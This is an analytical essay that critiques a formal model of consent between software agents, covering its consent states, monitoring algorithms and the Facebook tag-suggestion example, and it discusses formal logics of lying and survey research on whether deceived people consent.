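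- Consent must be feasible, meaning that the receiver can reach the stated goal within the agreed norms. An owner who lets a friend ride her motorcycle, knowing that it is broken, does not meet this requirement.
- The mere passing of time does not end consent. This is why the child may still drive the car after the parent has fallen asleep.

Apeiron and colleagues say that the third requirement, feasibility, follows from the negotiation between the parties, but none of their algorithms checks it. Consent to ride the broken motorcycle would therefore come into force like any other and stay in force until it expired or someone withdrew it.

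### The five parts of a consent

The paper's main example is Case 122 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI. An early version of Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature scanned users' photos and suggested who was in them. It allegedly also stored biometric data from the faces without consent, in violation of an Illinois law.

The model records each consent as a "consent instance" with five parts:

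$$\langle G, R, N, g, t \rangle$$

$G$ is the consent giver, $R$ the consent receiver, $N$ the set of norms they have negotiated, $g$ the receiver's stated goal and $t$ the action that needs consent. An action is itself a pair, made up of its effect and the resource it uses. With $U$ for the user and $F$ for Facebook, consent to a scan looks like this:

$$\big\langle U,\ F,\ \{AU, CO\},\ \mathit{suggestTag},\ \langle \mathit{scannedPhoto}, \mathit{photo} \rangle \big\rangle$$

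The negotiated norms normally include at least one authorisation, $AU$, and one commitment, $CO$. Here they are

$$AU = \big\langle U,\ F,\ \mathit{uploadedPhoto} \wedge \neg\mathit{deletedAccount},\ \langle \mathit{scannedPhoto}, \mathit{photo} \rangle \big\rangle$$

$$CO = \langle F,\ U,\ \mathit{scannedPhoto},\ \mathit{suggestTag} \rangle$$

The user authorises Facebook to scan the photo from when she uploads it until she deletes her account. Every authorisation has a condition of this form, $c_{\mathrm{det}} \wedge \neg c_{\mathrm{exp}}$, where $c_{\mathrm{det}}$ makes it active and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ makes it expire. Facebook commits to suggesting a tag if it scans the photo.

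These norms are added to a larger set, $L$, which also contains the whole system's background norms. In the example, $L$ prohibits every agent from acting on a resource that belongs to someone else, so Facebook is not allowed to delete the user's account, scan her photo or store biometric data from it. The negotiated authorisation lifts only the prohibition on scanning. According to Apeiron and colleagues, Facebook went wrong in Case 122 by storing the data although nobody had lifted the prohibition on storing it.

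The authorisation prevails over the prohibition because the model gives priority to the most recent norm. This rule is convenient here but risky elsewhere. If a legislature bans all scanning of children's photos and a parent consents to a scan the next day, the consent overrides the ban because it is newer. A hospital that wants some of its rules to apply regardless of patients' consent needs a different priority rule.

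### What the commitment adds

Apeiron and colleagues require a commitment so that the receiver has to state its goal. In her doctoral paper, Apeiron gives the further reason that the authorisation fixes where the interaction begins and the commitment where it ends, while the receiver stays free to adapt what it does in between.

The parties may leave out the commitment when the giver offers consent without being asked. In one of the paper's nine use cases, a hacker takes over a user's account, and the user tells Facebook that it can delete the account because she won't use it any more. Facebook has stated no goal, so $\top$ takes the goal's place in the instance $\langle U, F, \{AU\}, \top, t \rangle$. The paper mistakenly gives the expiry condition as $\neg\mathit{deletedAccount}$, which is true as long as the account exists, so the consent would expire as soon as the user gave it. The condition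 should presumably be $\mathit{deletedAccount}$.

For consent that someone has asked for, the commitment is an odd fit, because it turns the receiver's own aim into a debt to the giver. When Ruben asks to read Vera's record for a sleep study, the corresponding commitment is

$$\langle r,\ v,\ \mathit{read},\ \mathit{studyDone} \rangle$$

If his funding runs out and he abandons the study, he has violated her consent, though she may not mind. If he completes the study and also uses her record for research on back pain, he has kept the commitment. Most patients would probably object more to the back pain research than to the abandoned study.

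A purpose limit therefore has to come from a further norm. The model allows this, since $N$ may contain any additional authorisations, commitments or prohibitions that the parties agree on. For instance, someone who lends a car for a house move may forbid the borrower to park it in front of the old house, which is in a dangerous neighbourhood. Vera and Ruben could similarly prohibit using the record for anything except the sleep study. But Apeiron aims to leave open what happens between beginning and end. Here, that would leave Ruben free to choose how he stores, copies and shares the file, which may be what Vera cares about most.

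### Whose photo is it?

The formulas for Case 122 leave out some of the people involved. Suppose Ana uploads a photo of herself and Ben. In the model the photo is Ana's resource, so her consent is enough for the scan, even though Tag Suggestions identified the faces in photos, including Ben's. Apeiron and colleagues say that the Illinois law gives people sovereignty over their own biometric data, but their formulas list only the photo and the account as resources. If Ana agreed to the storage of biometric data from her photo, the model would not classify storing Ben's as a violation.

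For simplicity, the model gives each resource a single owner and leaves group ownership for later work. A designer could partly handle group ownership now by listing each person's face data as a separate resource. Facebook would then need Ben's consent to store his face data, but it might have to scan the photo to find out that he is in it.

### Seven states

A consent instance is always in one of seven states. Five of them are final.

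| State | When a consent is in this state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties have not yet agreed on the norms | Facebook has asked to scan the photo |
| Deferred (final) | They failed to agree | The user refuses to let Facebook collect biometric data, and Facebook insists |
| Active | The agreed norms are in force | The user has agreed, and Facebook has not scanned yet |
| Unrealised (final) | The authorisation expired before the receiver used it | The user deletes her account before the scan |
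| Renegotiate (final) | One of the parties has withdrawn | The user changes her settings before the scan |
| Honoured (final) | The parties have fulfilled all the norms | Facebook scans the photo and suggests a tag |
| Violated (final) | Someone has violated at least one norm | Facebook scans the photo and suggests no tag |

None of the seven states represents consent that was invalid from the start. Two of the state names are also misleading, because a Deferred consent is one the parties failed to agree on, and a consent in Renegotiate has ended. If the parties negotiate again, they may create a new instance of consent.

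"Negotiation" here means any interaction that puts a consent into force, including an ordinary request on a web page, so Vera completes a negotiation by tapping yes. The model allows real bargaining but does not require it, so a website could adopt the model while keeping the take-it-or-leave-it terms that Singh criticised.

### Asking for consent

Three of the paper's four algorithms take an agent from wanting to do something to having consent for it.

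Algorithm 1 determines whose consent an agent needs before it acts by looking up who owns the resource. If the agent owns it, or already has the owner's authorisation for the action, the algorithm returns the agent's own name, meaning that it need not ask anyone. Otherwise it returns the owner's name. For example, if a user wants to delete her own account, the algorithm returns her name, so she can go ahead. It also returns her name if Facebook wants to scan her photo, so Facebook must ask her first.

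This algorithm receives the action but not the goal. Suppose Ruben has Vera's authorisation to read her record for the sleep study, and his agent now wants to read it again for the research on back pain. The action is still $\langle \mathit{read}, \mathit{record} \rangle$, so if the authorisation is in force, the algorithm reports that the agent need not ask, which contradicts the requirement that a new goal makes a new consent. As the paper describes it, the algorithm also checks only that an authorisation exists, not that its condition holds. An agent could learn that it has consent to scan a photo and then breach the authorisation by scanning before the user has published the upload. Giving the algorithm the goal and the current state of the system would easily repair both faults.

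The owner may be hard to identify. *The Axiom of Consent* warns that resource permissions, vetoes and default rules show who controls something in practice, and that such control is not evidence of a right to decide. The hospital's administrators can open Vera's record, so a careless lookup of access settings could return one of them as the record's owner.

To solicit consent, Algorithm 2 creates a consent instance in the Negotiating state with an empty set of norms, and the two agents negotiate. If they succeed, the algorithm adds the agreed norms and makes the consent Active. If they fail, it makes the consent Deferred and leaves every prohibition unchanged.

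The receiver's goal can change on the way. In one use case, Facebook asks to scan a photo for the combined goal

$$\mathit{suggestTag} \wedge \mathit{collectBioData}$$

The user accepts the tag but refuses the collection of biometric data. Facebook agrees, and the instance records the revised goal $\mathit{suggestTag} \wedge \neg\mathit{collectBioData}$. In the next use case, Facebook refuses her condition, so it gets no consent for either purpose and is still not allowed to scan the photo.

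The definition of a consent instance lists the giver first, but this algorithm lists the receiver first. A program that relied on both would sometimes record Facebook as the party who consented to the scan. The larger problem is that Apeiron and colleagues specify what the negotiation returns (success or failure, a set of norms and a goal) but not what has to happen before it may return "success". Every later step is the same whether or not Vera read the request, understood it or was awake.

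**Reasoning.** Algorithm 3 combines the other two. If the agent needs someone's consent, it decides which goal to state, which may differ from its real goal, and then asks for consent. If the negotiation succeeds, the algorithm adds the agreed norms to the system and returns "true"; otherwise it returns "false". Apeiron and colleagues claim that their model can identify deception, and the gap between real and stated goals would matter most for that claim. If the algorithm returns "false", the agent can still act and violate the norm, like the mechanic who orders a part without approval.

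### Monitoring consent

Once a consent is Active, Algorithm 4 checks it against the current state of the system. It runs four tests in a fixed order and stops at the first one that succeeds.

1. If the authorisation has expired and the receiver has not acted, the consent becomes Unrealised.
2. If anyone has violated a negotiated norm, it becomes Violated.
3. If the parties have satisfied every negotiated norm, it becomes Honoured.
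4. If anyone has stated a withdrawal, it moves to Renegotiate.

If all four tests fail, the consent stays Active. The algorithm never looks again at a consent that has reached a final state.

If $AU$ and $CO$ are the only negotiated norms and the algorithm has not run since the consent became Active, the results depend on what has happened by the time of the check.

| Events, in order | Result of the check |
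|---|---|
| User deletes her account | Unrealised |
| User withdraws | Renegotiate |
| Facebook scans | Violated |
| Facebook scans, then suggests a tag | Honoured |
| Facebook scans, stores biometric data, then suggests a tag | Honoured |
| Facebook scans, then the user withdraws | Violated |
| User withdraws, then Facebook scans and suggests a tag | Honoured |

Several of these results are wrong, or at least surprising.

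### Between the scan and the tag

In this model, a commitment is violated in a state $S$ when its antecedent is true there and its goal is not. For the photo, that means

$$S \models \mathit{scannedPhoto} \quad \text{and} \quad S \not\models \mathit{suggestTag}$$

where $\models$ stands for "makes true". There is no deadline. If Facebook scans a photo at noon and needs two seconds to suggest a tag, it is in breach for those two seconds. A check during that time makes the consent Violated, and since Violated is a final state, the tag comes too late to change it.

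Singh's commitments don't have this problem, because a debtor violates one only when it becomes certain that he will never do what he undertook. By the formula above, Ruben has violated Vera's consent by the evening of 10 March, the day his agent reads the record, even though he might still finish the study in December.

Checking less often can avoid treating punctual receivers as violators, but it can also miss a receiver who ignores a withdrawal. If nobody checks until the tag has appeared, the consent ends up Honoured, as it should. But the case in the last row of the table also becomes possible, where the user withdraws, Facebook scans the photo anyway, and the consent still ends up Honoured. This happens because the authorisation depends only on the upload and the account, so a scan after her withdrawal doesn't violate it, and the test for Honoured comes before the test for withdrawal.

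A deadline would remove the need to choose. Let $\mathit{hourPassed}$ become true one hour after the scan, and write the commitment as

$$\langle F,\ U,\ \mathit{scannedPhoto} \wedge \mathit{hourPassed},\ \mathit{suggestTag} \rangle$$

During that hour Facebook has neither satisfied nor violated the commitment, so the consent stays Active and the system can check it after every event. This changes only slightly the paper's definition, which requires the commitment's antecedent to be exactly the effect of the authorised action.

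Timing also causes trouble for authorisations. An agent violates an authorisation if it acts before the authorisation becomes active or after it expires. But the monitoring algorithm receives only the current state, in which both $\mathit{scannedPhoto}$ and $\mathit{deletedAccount}$ may be true. This state is the same whether Facebook scanned the photo before the user deleted her account, which was permitted, or afterwards, which was not. The system needs a log of when each event happened to distinguish the two cases.

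*Anumati* (2026), a preprint on consent between software agents, is more concerned with such records. It objects that consent is usually recorded as a timestamp, which proves that someone accepted the terms but not that anybody then kept to them. It proposes separate records for policies, consents and "adherence events", linked in a chain of versions, so that others can audit what an agent did under which version of the terms. Ruben's agent would leave evidence that it read the record on 10 March under the terms Vera accepted on 1 March. This evidence doesn't determine what counts as a violation, but the monitoring algorithm needs this kind of information to decide correctly.

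### Storing the biometric data

The fifth row of the table is close to what Facebook allegedly did, and the model classifies it as Honoured. Storing biometric data violates a prohibition in $L$, the background norms, but the monitoring algorithm checks only $N$, the norms that Facebook and the user negotiated. Facebook satisfied every norm in $N$ because it used the authorisation properly and kept its commitment by suggesting a tag.

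One can defend this result. The user's consent covered the scan, and Facebook did with the scan what it had undertaken to do. The storage breached a different duty, which her consent did not affect. On this view, the system should report a breach of the background prohibition and leave the consent's state unchanged. But Apeiron and colleagues call the storage a consent violation, and an auditor who looked for consent violations by searching for instances marked Violated would not find it.

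The revised goal in the negotiation example, $\mathit{suggestTag} \wedge \neg\mathit{collectBioData}$, does not solve the problem. The paper's description of an honoured consent requires that the norms are satisfied and that this goal is true, but the algorithm has no separate test for the goal, and the commitment in the example still mentions only $\mathit{suggestTag}$. Even if a designer put the whole revised goal into the commitment, nothing in the formulas would connect $\mathit{collectBioData}$ to the action whose effect is $\mathit{storedBioData}$. Facebook could perform the action while $\mathit{collectBioData}$ remained false in the model.

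It is simpler to copy the storage prohibition into $N$, which the model permits. If Facebook then stores the data before the consent reaches a final state, the consent becomes Violated. If Facebook suggests a tag on Monday and stores the data on Tuesday, the result depends on when a prohibition counts as satisfied, which the paper leaves to whoever defines the prohibition. If the consent becomes Honoured on Monday, storing the data on Tuesday will not change it. A storage prohibition has no natural point at which it is satisfied, so a consent that includes one should probably stay Active for as long as the prohibition applies.

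### Withdrawal as a state

In the paper's example of withdrawal, the user changes her settings *before* Facebook scans the photo. The system registers her withdrawal as a proposition, the consent moves to Renegotiate, and the system removes the negotiated norms from $L$. The old prohibition on scanning then applies again. This is an advantage over consent as release, where Vera needed Ruben or the hospital to restore his duty.

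Withdrawal works much less well after the action. Once Facebook has scanned the photo, the consent is Violated if no tag has appeared and Honoured if one has. The tests for these two states come before the test for withdrawal, so with only the two standard norms, a consent can never reach Renegotiate after the receiver has acted. When Vera withdraws on 20 March, the reading of 10 March has already settled the state of her consent, and her message doesn't change it.

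Whether Ruben may take further readings depends on whether his authorisation stays in $L$ after the consent reaches a final state. The paper says that the system may add or remove norms according to the state of the consent, for example when a consent is created or revoked, but it does not say what happens to the authorisation once a consent is Honoured or Violated. If the system removes it, each consent can be used only once, and a study that needs weekly readings needs a new consent every week. If the system keeps it, Ruben can continue taking readings without any monitoring, and Vera can't stop him by withdrawing.

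One merit of the order of the tests is that a receiver can't escape a breach by withdrawing. Both parties have the power to withdraw, because Apeiron and colleagues hold that both must agree on the consent for as long as it lasts. Suppose a designer adds a deadline, so that the consent stays Active for an hour after the scan. Facebook could then scan the photo, withdraw ten minutes later and owe no tag, since withdrawal removes the commitment together with the authorisation. Losing a tag is trivial, but Ruben could read Vera's record and then withdraw to escape a commitment to store it safely. A designer who adds deadlines should therefore let withdrawal end the authorisation but not the commitments the receiver already owes.

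*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), a preprint on patients' control over their health data, gives a patient's instruction a simpler life cycle with three states. The instruction begins as a Draft, which has no effect, becomes Active once the system has validated it, and becomes Inactive when it ends. The patient can move it from Active to Inactive at any time, even if someone has already used the access it gave. Vera's withdrawal on 20 March would take effect under this scheme, whatever had happened on the 10th. Inactive doesn't by itself show whether the patient revoked the instruction or it expired, and there is no state for a receiver who broke the terms.

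Much of the trouble in the 2025 model comes from using a single state to record both whether Ruben may still read and whether he has kept to what he agreed. These can vary independently. He may have broken an undertaking while his permission continues, or kept every undertaking until Vera withdrew. A model with separate variables for the permission and the receiver's performance could record all the combinations.

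### Worked cases, simulations and plans

The evidence for the model consists of the nine use cases, all of which build on the photo example. They demonstrate what the algorithms are meant to do in situations the designers chose. Small changes to those situations can produce results the designers presumably did not intend, as the table of events shows. Apeiron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not built the model into a working multi-agent system or run a user study.

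A master's thesis from Utrecht, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, extends the model by simulating agents that share resources. It uses three agent personas and varies how sensitive the agents are to consent, to find the effects on each persona and on the whole system. The thesis also tries the model with large language models and reports that they can "internalize and reason about" it. Simulations like these can show how a society of agents behaves when more of its members respect consent, but not whether the model recognises consent correctly, because the simulated agents have no view of their own about what they agreed to. A language model that reasons well about the seven states would also reproduce their faults, for instance by reporting that Ruben was in breach on 10 March.

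The first item in the research plan in Apeiron's doctoral paper is to ask people how they would expect a consensual interaction to turn out and compare their answers with the model's. The photo example would make a good test, since few people seem likely to call a two-second wait for a tag a violation, or to say that Facebook honoured a consent that the user had withdrawn.

But a designer may not always want a model to agree with ordinary intuitions. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent*, tested people's judgements in more than two dozen scenarios and found that, contrary to the prevailing theories of consent, most laypeople think someone can consent even when another person has defrauded them. If a model and its test subjects both accept Vera's yes in the insurer variant, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

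Apeiron also plans a simulation that compares three pairs of agents: two using a human-inspired representation of consent, two using a current one, and one of each. The mixed pair is probably the most realistic, because Vera's hospital and Ruben's university may well buy their software from different suppliers. The simulation will examine how norms emerge between the agents and how well they detect violations.

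Another part of the plan concerns group consent. Its example is an agent deciding whether to post a group photo when the people in it have consented to different degrees. The five-part record allows only one giver. A designer could create a separate instance for each person and post the photo only if all of them are Active, but then anyone could block the post, including someone who is barely in the frame. The weighted threshold in *The Axiom of Consent* would avoid this by giving that person a small stake. *The Axiom of Consent* recognises that somebody must first decide who counts as affected and how to compare their stakes.

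Finally, Apeiron proposes to grade how serious a violation is and determine who is to blame, using the agent's intention and its choice of actions. At present, a late tag and the sale of a million users' photos would both lead to the same state, Violated. That state doesn't identify the violator, although the violated norm usually does, since each norm specifies the party it binds. Intention is harder to recover because the monitoring algorithm receives the state of the system and the norms, and the only goal in the instance is the one the receiver chose to state.

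## What happens when the consent giver was deceived?

Ruben's lie about the insurer is only one way a false belief could lead Vera to agree. A model can handle one of the following four cases and miss the others.

- *False purpose.* Ruben says he wants the record for a sleep study, but he has promised it to an insurer.
- *False fact.* The study is real, but Ruben says that the hospital's ethics board has approved it, and the board has not.
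- *Withheld fact.* The study is real and the board has approved it. Ruben doesn't mention that a maker of sleeping pills pays half the costs, and Vera would have refused if she had known.
- *Mistake.* Ruben's request is honest and complete. It asks for the whole record, but Vera reads it quickly and thinks it asks only for last year's sleep tests.

None of the four cases meets Singh's criterion of true and complete beliefs. The first two also fail his honesty criterion, and it is debatable whether the case where Ruben keeps quiet about the pill maker does too.

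### Ruben's permission in three models

The table shows whether Ruben may read the record if the hospital uses a simple form of each approach. In the commitment model, Vera releases him from a general duty to stay out. In the power model, she creates Singh's authorisation $\mathit{Aut}(r, v, \mathit{study}, \mathit{read})$. In the counts-as model, her "I agree" has an effect only if her beliefs about the purpose, the approval, the sponsors and the extent of the request are true.

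| Case | Release of a commitment | Power to authorise | Counts-as rule with a condition on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False purpose | Permitted, though his statement was a breach | Not permitted to read for the insurer | Not permitted |
| False fact | Permitted, though his statement was a breach | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Withheld fact | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if she has no belief about other sponsors |
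| Mistake | Permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |

In the commitment model, a false statement about the ethics board is a breach, like a false statement of purpose, but Vera's release still stands. The statement is a breach even if Ruben misread the board's letter and believed what he wrote, so the model doesn't distinguish lying from carelessness. Ruben commits no breach by keeping quiet about the pill maker, because he hasn't asserted anything. The hospital could require disclosure with a commitment such as $C(r, v, \mathit{ask}, \mathit{name\_sponsors})$, but if Ruben broke it, Vera would have grounds for complaint and he would still have permission.

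The power model gives a better result for the false purpose, because Vera's authorisation never covered a reading for the insurer. Some philosophers likewise treat deception as exceeding the limits of consent. Bromwich and Millum, whom Sommers cites, discuss a woman who agrees to sex with a man after he falsely tells her he is single. In their view, she waived her right only for sex with him as a single man, so he acts on a waiver she never gave.

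American courts have dealt with lies much like Ruben's. In *United States v. Montes-Reyes*, drug agents got into a suspect's hotel room by saying they were looking for a kidnapped child, and the court held that he had not consented voluntarily to the search. According to Sommers, some courts that reject such searches hold that the officers went beyond what the person agreed to, while others hold that the fraud interfered with the person's ability to decide for himself. These reasons lead to different results for Vera. If Ruben only exceeded the limits of her consent, he may still read the record next week for a genuine study, but if his lie made her consent invalid, he may not read it at all until she agrees again.

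To cover the false fact, a designer would have to extend the condition to $\mathit{study} \wedge \mathit{approved}$. To cover the withheld fact, the designer would also have to require that no drug company is paying. But nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter to some patient. As for the mistake, one could argue that Vera used her power only over the sleep tests, because Hohfeld requires a deliberate act, but the hospital's server received a yes to the request as Ruben wrote it.

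The counts-as rule deals with false beliefs most thoroughly, because it applies the earlier test of Vera's belief about the study to every relevant proposition $p$:

$$B_v\,p \rightarrow p$$

This condition has a gap where a fact is missing. Let $s$ mean that the pill maker pays half the costs. If Vera assumes that no drug company is involved, she believes $\neg s$, her belief is false and the condition fails. If she has never thought about sponsors, she has no belief to test, so the condition holds and Ruben gets his permission. To protect her, the designer also needs the reverse requirement,

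$$s \rightarrow B_v\,s$$

which says that if the pill maker is paying, Vera must believe that it is. This is the "complete" half of Singh's truth criterion, and it places the burden of informing her on whoever wants the consent to be valid.

Neither condition refers to Ruben. If Vera misunderstands a clear request, her yes is void and his reading is a breach, even though he couldn't have noticed her mistake. A hospital might accept that for the sake of its patients, but researchers could then never rely on a yes. If the hospital wants consent to remain valid when Vera makes her own mistake but not when Ruben deceives her, its rule has to take into account what Ruben did.

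### Lying and deceiving in formal logic

Researchers on multi-agent systems have defined dishonesty with some care. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use a logic with operators for what an agent believes, intends and communicates to another agent. To keep communication apart from commitment, $\mathit{Tell}_{rv}\,\sigma$ will mean here that Ruben communicates $\sigma$ to Vera. Ruben is sincere if he believes $\sigma$. He lies if he believes it is false, and the most common definition adds that he intends her to believe it:

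$$\mathit{Tell}_{rv}\,\sigma \;\wedge\; B_r\,\neg\sigma \;\wedge\; I_r\,B_v\,\sigma$$

*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) compares formal definitions with the conditions most philosophers accept. Heidenreich found that this formula, from an earlier paper by Sakama and others, was the first to meet all of them. One rival definition required only that the speaker intend to seem sincere, and another did not mention a hearer.

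The formula doesn't require $\sigma$ to be false. Suppose Ruben tells Vera that the ethics board has approved the study. He believes it hasn't, but the board approved it that morning. He has lied, but Vera's belief is true, and it is hard to see why her consent should fail. Now suppose the board hasn't approved the study, but Ruben misreads its letter and tells Vera in good faith that it has. He hasn't lied, but she is as misinformed as if he had. A rule that voids consent whenever the receiver lies therefore gives doubtful results in both cases.

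Deception is a closer match because it depends on what happens to the hearer. On Heidenreich's account, someone deceives only if the evidence they supply leads the hearer to a false conclusion. They need not say anything false. In one of Heidenreich's examples, an estate agent truthfully remarks that a floor is shining so that the customer will infer that it is of high quality. Ruben could similarly write "the university is paying for this study" when it is paying for half.

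Complete silence is harder to classify. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a paper on the logic of lying, mentions the view that an omission is not a lie. Heidenreich treats withholding information as a separate form of dishonesty, in which someone intentionally doesn't offer information that would help another person reach a true belief or correct a false one. Sakama, in *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction*, distinguishes leading someone to a wrong conclusion from preventing her from finding the right explanation. If Vera wonders why a sleep study asks about her prescriptions, Ruben keeps her from working out the answer by leaving out the pill maker's name, which would explain the question.

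The logic of Sakama and colleagues also brings out a difference between lying about a purpose and being wrong about a fact. One of its axioms is

$$\neg I_r\,\varphi \rightarrow B_r\,\neg I_r\,\varphi$$

In words, if Ruben doesn't intend something, he believes he doesn't intend it. Suppose he tells Vera "I intend to do a sleep study" when he has no such intention. By the axiom, he believes his statement is false, so he cannot have made an honest mistake. He could be honestly mistaken about the ethics board, since no axiom guarantees that his beliefs about it are true.

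Software agents weaken this result. The axiom covers only an agent's beliefs about its own intentions. If Ruben tells his research agent that the record is for a study, and the agent repeats this to Vera, the agent is sincere because it believes what it says. Ruben has still misled Vera, without ever sending her a message. The logic also concerns intentions to act now, whereas Ruben's statement on 1 March is about what he will do with a record he reads on the 10th. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* likewise models lies about propositions but leaves out lies about planned actions.

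None of this yet affects Ruben's duty. The language of Sakama and colleagues has no operator for permission or obligation, so it can express that he lied to Vera but not that he still has to stay out of her record. Heidenreich mentions a definition of fraud that comes somewhat closer because it connects the lie to something the victim does. She must use the false information and lose money or property as a result. But this definition concerns her loss, not whether her agreement was valid, and Vera may lose neither money nor property when someone reads her file.

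A designer can make the connection by putting deception into the condition of a counts-as rule:

$$\mathit{cond} = \neg\big(\mathit{Tell}_{rv}\,\sigma \wedge B_r\,\neg\sigma \wedge I_r\,B_v\,\sigma \wedge \neg\sigma \wedge B_v\,\sigma\big)$$

Under this rule, "I agree" has no effect if Ruben told Vera something false, knew that it was false, meant her to believe it, and she did. Her consent still counts if she misread something herself, as the hospital wanted. But the rule also wrongly cancels her consent if she already believed $\sigma$ because a friend had told her, or if $\sigma$ is a trivial boast about how long the study took to set up. The rule needs to require that she agreed *because of* the lie, or that she would have refused without it. Operators for belief, intention and communication don't express what Vera would have done in other circumstances.

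### Testing the stated goal

Apeiron and colleagues claim that their model makes it possible to identify insincere consent and deception, and to determine who is culpable. They support the claim about deception by distinguishing an agent's goal from its stated goal. When Ruben's agent needs consent, the function *determineStatedGoal* takes the real goal $g$ and returns the goal $g_R$ that the agent will announce.

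The difference then disappears from the record, because the agent passes on only $g_R$. If Ruben wants to help an insurer and announces a sleep study, the result is

$$\big\langle v,\ r,\ N,\ \mathit{studyDone},\ \langle \mathit{read}, \mathit{record} \rangle \big\rangle$$

An honest researcher produces the same instance as a deceptive one. None of the nine use cases tests the difference, because no agent in them announces a false goal. For example, Facebook openly asks for the biometric data it wants.

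The system therefore has to detect deception from what the receiver does later. Suppose Ruben lied on 1 March, his agent read the record on 10 March, and the system checks the consent at the end of the year. Three courses of events give different results.

| What Ruben does after the reading | Result |
|---|---|
| He never carries out a study | Violated |
| He finishes a study and also sends the insurer a copy of the record | Honoured, or Violated if the negotiated norms prohibit copying |
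| He finishes a study whose published results are what the insurer wanted | Honoured |

If Ruben never carries out a study, he breaks his commitment to achieve the stated goal. The model flags him, but it would also flag an honest researcher whose funding ran out. Apeiron and colleagues note that an agent may violate a consent inadvertently when the agreed norms make its goal impossible to reach.

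If he finishes a study and sends the insurer a copy, the model flags him only if the negotiated norms ban copying, as with Facebook's storage of biometric data. Even then, it detects the prohibited act rather than the deception. It would also flag a researcher who was honest on 1 March and only decided to send the copy in April.

In the last row, the insurer secretly funds a real study because it wants evidence for charging poor sleepers more, but it never sees Vera's record. Ruben performs one authorised act, which achieves both the stated goal and the hidden one, so the algorithm has nothing to flag. Vera may mind this use more than she would mind an unfinished study.

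A negotiated limit on purpose would help only if its wording included hidden goals. As Apeiron and colleagues word it, the limit covers using the resource for a *stated* goal other than the agreed one, and a deceiver doesn't state his other goal. The notation is a greater obstacle. In the worked example, a prohibition covers an action and not the purpose behind it, so a ban on $\langle \mathit{read}, \mathit{record} \rangle$ would stop the study as well. The designer could invent another effect, $\mathit{readForInsurer}$, and prohibit that, but the system would then need to determine whether the single reading on 10 March had made it true, and Ruben is the only witness.

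Later conduct can still be good evidence of an earlier lie. If Ruben asks forty patients for their records, an insurer pays him each time, and he completes no study, a reasonable observer would conclude that he never meant to do one. An investigator could infer this from the model's records, but none of the four algorithms does. Someone running a simulation could also read each agent's real goal and mark every case where $g \neq g_R$, but this would flag some honest agents too. If Ruben's real goal is promotion and he announces the study he hopes will earn it, his goals differ but he has deceived nobody.

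Apeiron and colleagues call consent *insincere* when the giver's outward act doesn't match their state of mind, as when Vera says yes while privately objecting. The instance records none of her beliefs, intentions or goals, so it doesn't distinguish a grudging yes from a glad one. They require that an act be enough for consent, so an insincere yes still counts, and Vera can't rely on a private reservation to accuse Ruben later. That seems fair to Ruben, but a system can apply the rule without identifying which consents were insincere.

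### A later breach and a consent that was never valid

Whether Ruben lied when he asked and whether he later misused the record are separate questions, and all four combinations can occur.

| | He uses the record only for the study | He also gives it to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| He was honest on 1 March | No wrong | A breach of a valid consent |
| He lied on 1 March | A lie with no later breach | A lie and a breach |

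The 2025 model's classification depends on the columns, whereas the validity of Vera's yes depends on the rows. Suppose Ruben has promised the record to an insurer, which goes bankrupt on 9 March. With no other use for the record, he carries out the study he had invented. The model classifies the consent as Honoured. But if deception makes consent void, his reading of the record on 10 March infringed Vera's claim regardless of the insurer's bankruptcy.

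If Ruben was honest and the insurer first approached him in April, he had valid consent on 10 March, though his later dealings with the insurer may be a serious breach. An investigator who infers from "Violated" that she never consented would wrongly condemn the 10 March reading as well.

The law treats consent obtained by a lie in more than one way. Sommers describes an 1888 case in which John De Leon lured a young woman onto a steamship to Panama by promising her work as a governess, when he meant to put her in a brothel. The court treated her agreement to board as void. In contract law, by contrast, a fraudulent statement makes an agreement voidable if the deceived party reasonably relied on it. A model that records only later breaches cannot represent consent as void or voidable.

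### What people think about deceived agreement

Sommers found in a series of experiments that most people think a deceived person can consent. She gave American adults short stories online and asked whether the person in the story had consented. In each story, someone will agree only if a certain condition is met. The other party knows this and tells her an outright lie about it, and she says yes. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank, who is married, tells her that he is not.

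Respondents in the first study answered on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 100, "very much".

| Subject of the lie | Respondents | Average rating of consent |
|---|---|---|
| What the police are searching a flat for | 58 | 82.5 |
| Whether a sexual partner is married | 100 | 77.2 |
| Whether a house has termites | 48 | 73.3 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 72.6 |
| Whether insurance covers ankle surgery | 97 | 66.6 |
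| A partner's HIV infection, which he then transmits | 52 | 49.4 |

Respondents still disapproved of the liars, rating Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and his likeability at 13. In a nationally representative sample of 231 people, the main result held for sex, surgery, police searches, research and contracts, with no significant differences between them. The stories about research and police searches are especially close to Ruben's false purpose, and in both the average respondent thought the deceived person had consented.

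One reply is that people took "consent" to mean just saying yes. Sommers tested this by comparing Frank's kind of lie with blackmail, where a man threatens to spread a woman's embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. She says yes in both stories, and a separate group had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The average consent rating was 75.7 after the lie and 31.4 after the threat. In another study of 151 people, agreement that the sex was consensual averaged 5.5 out of 7 after a lie, 3.9 when the woman was very drunk and 3.2 after blackmail. Respondents were evidently judging more than whether the woman said yes, and one wrote that the deceived woman "still had a choice, which she made".

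People also gave deceived agreement some moral weight. In another experiment, a surgeon corrects a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for a different operation. She wants the correction only if her insurance will pay for it. Some of the 101 respondents read that she had refused after hearing that it would not, and others read that she had agreed because the surgeon lied about the coverage. The average consent rating was 7.7 when she refused and 42.1 when she agreed because of the lie. Respondents thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes if he had lied to get her agreement than if she had refused.

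This experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the first study does. The average of 42 is below the middle of the scale. Of those who read about the lie, 60 per cent would have found the surgeon liable for battery, against 69 per cent of those who read about a refusal, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the ankle story, a very similar lie about insurance had produced an average of 66.6. People seem to see consent given under deception as much better than a refusal, but whether they see it as enough depends on the details.

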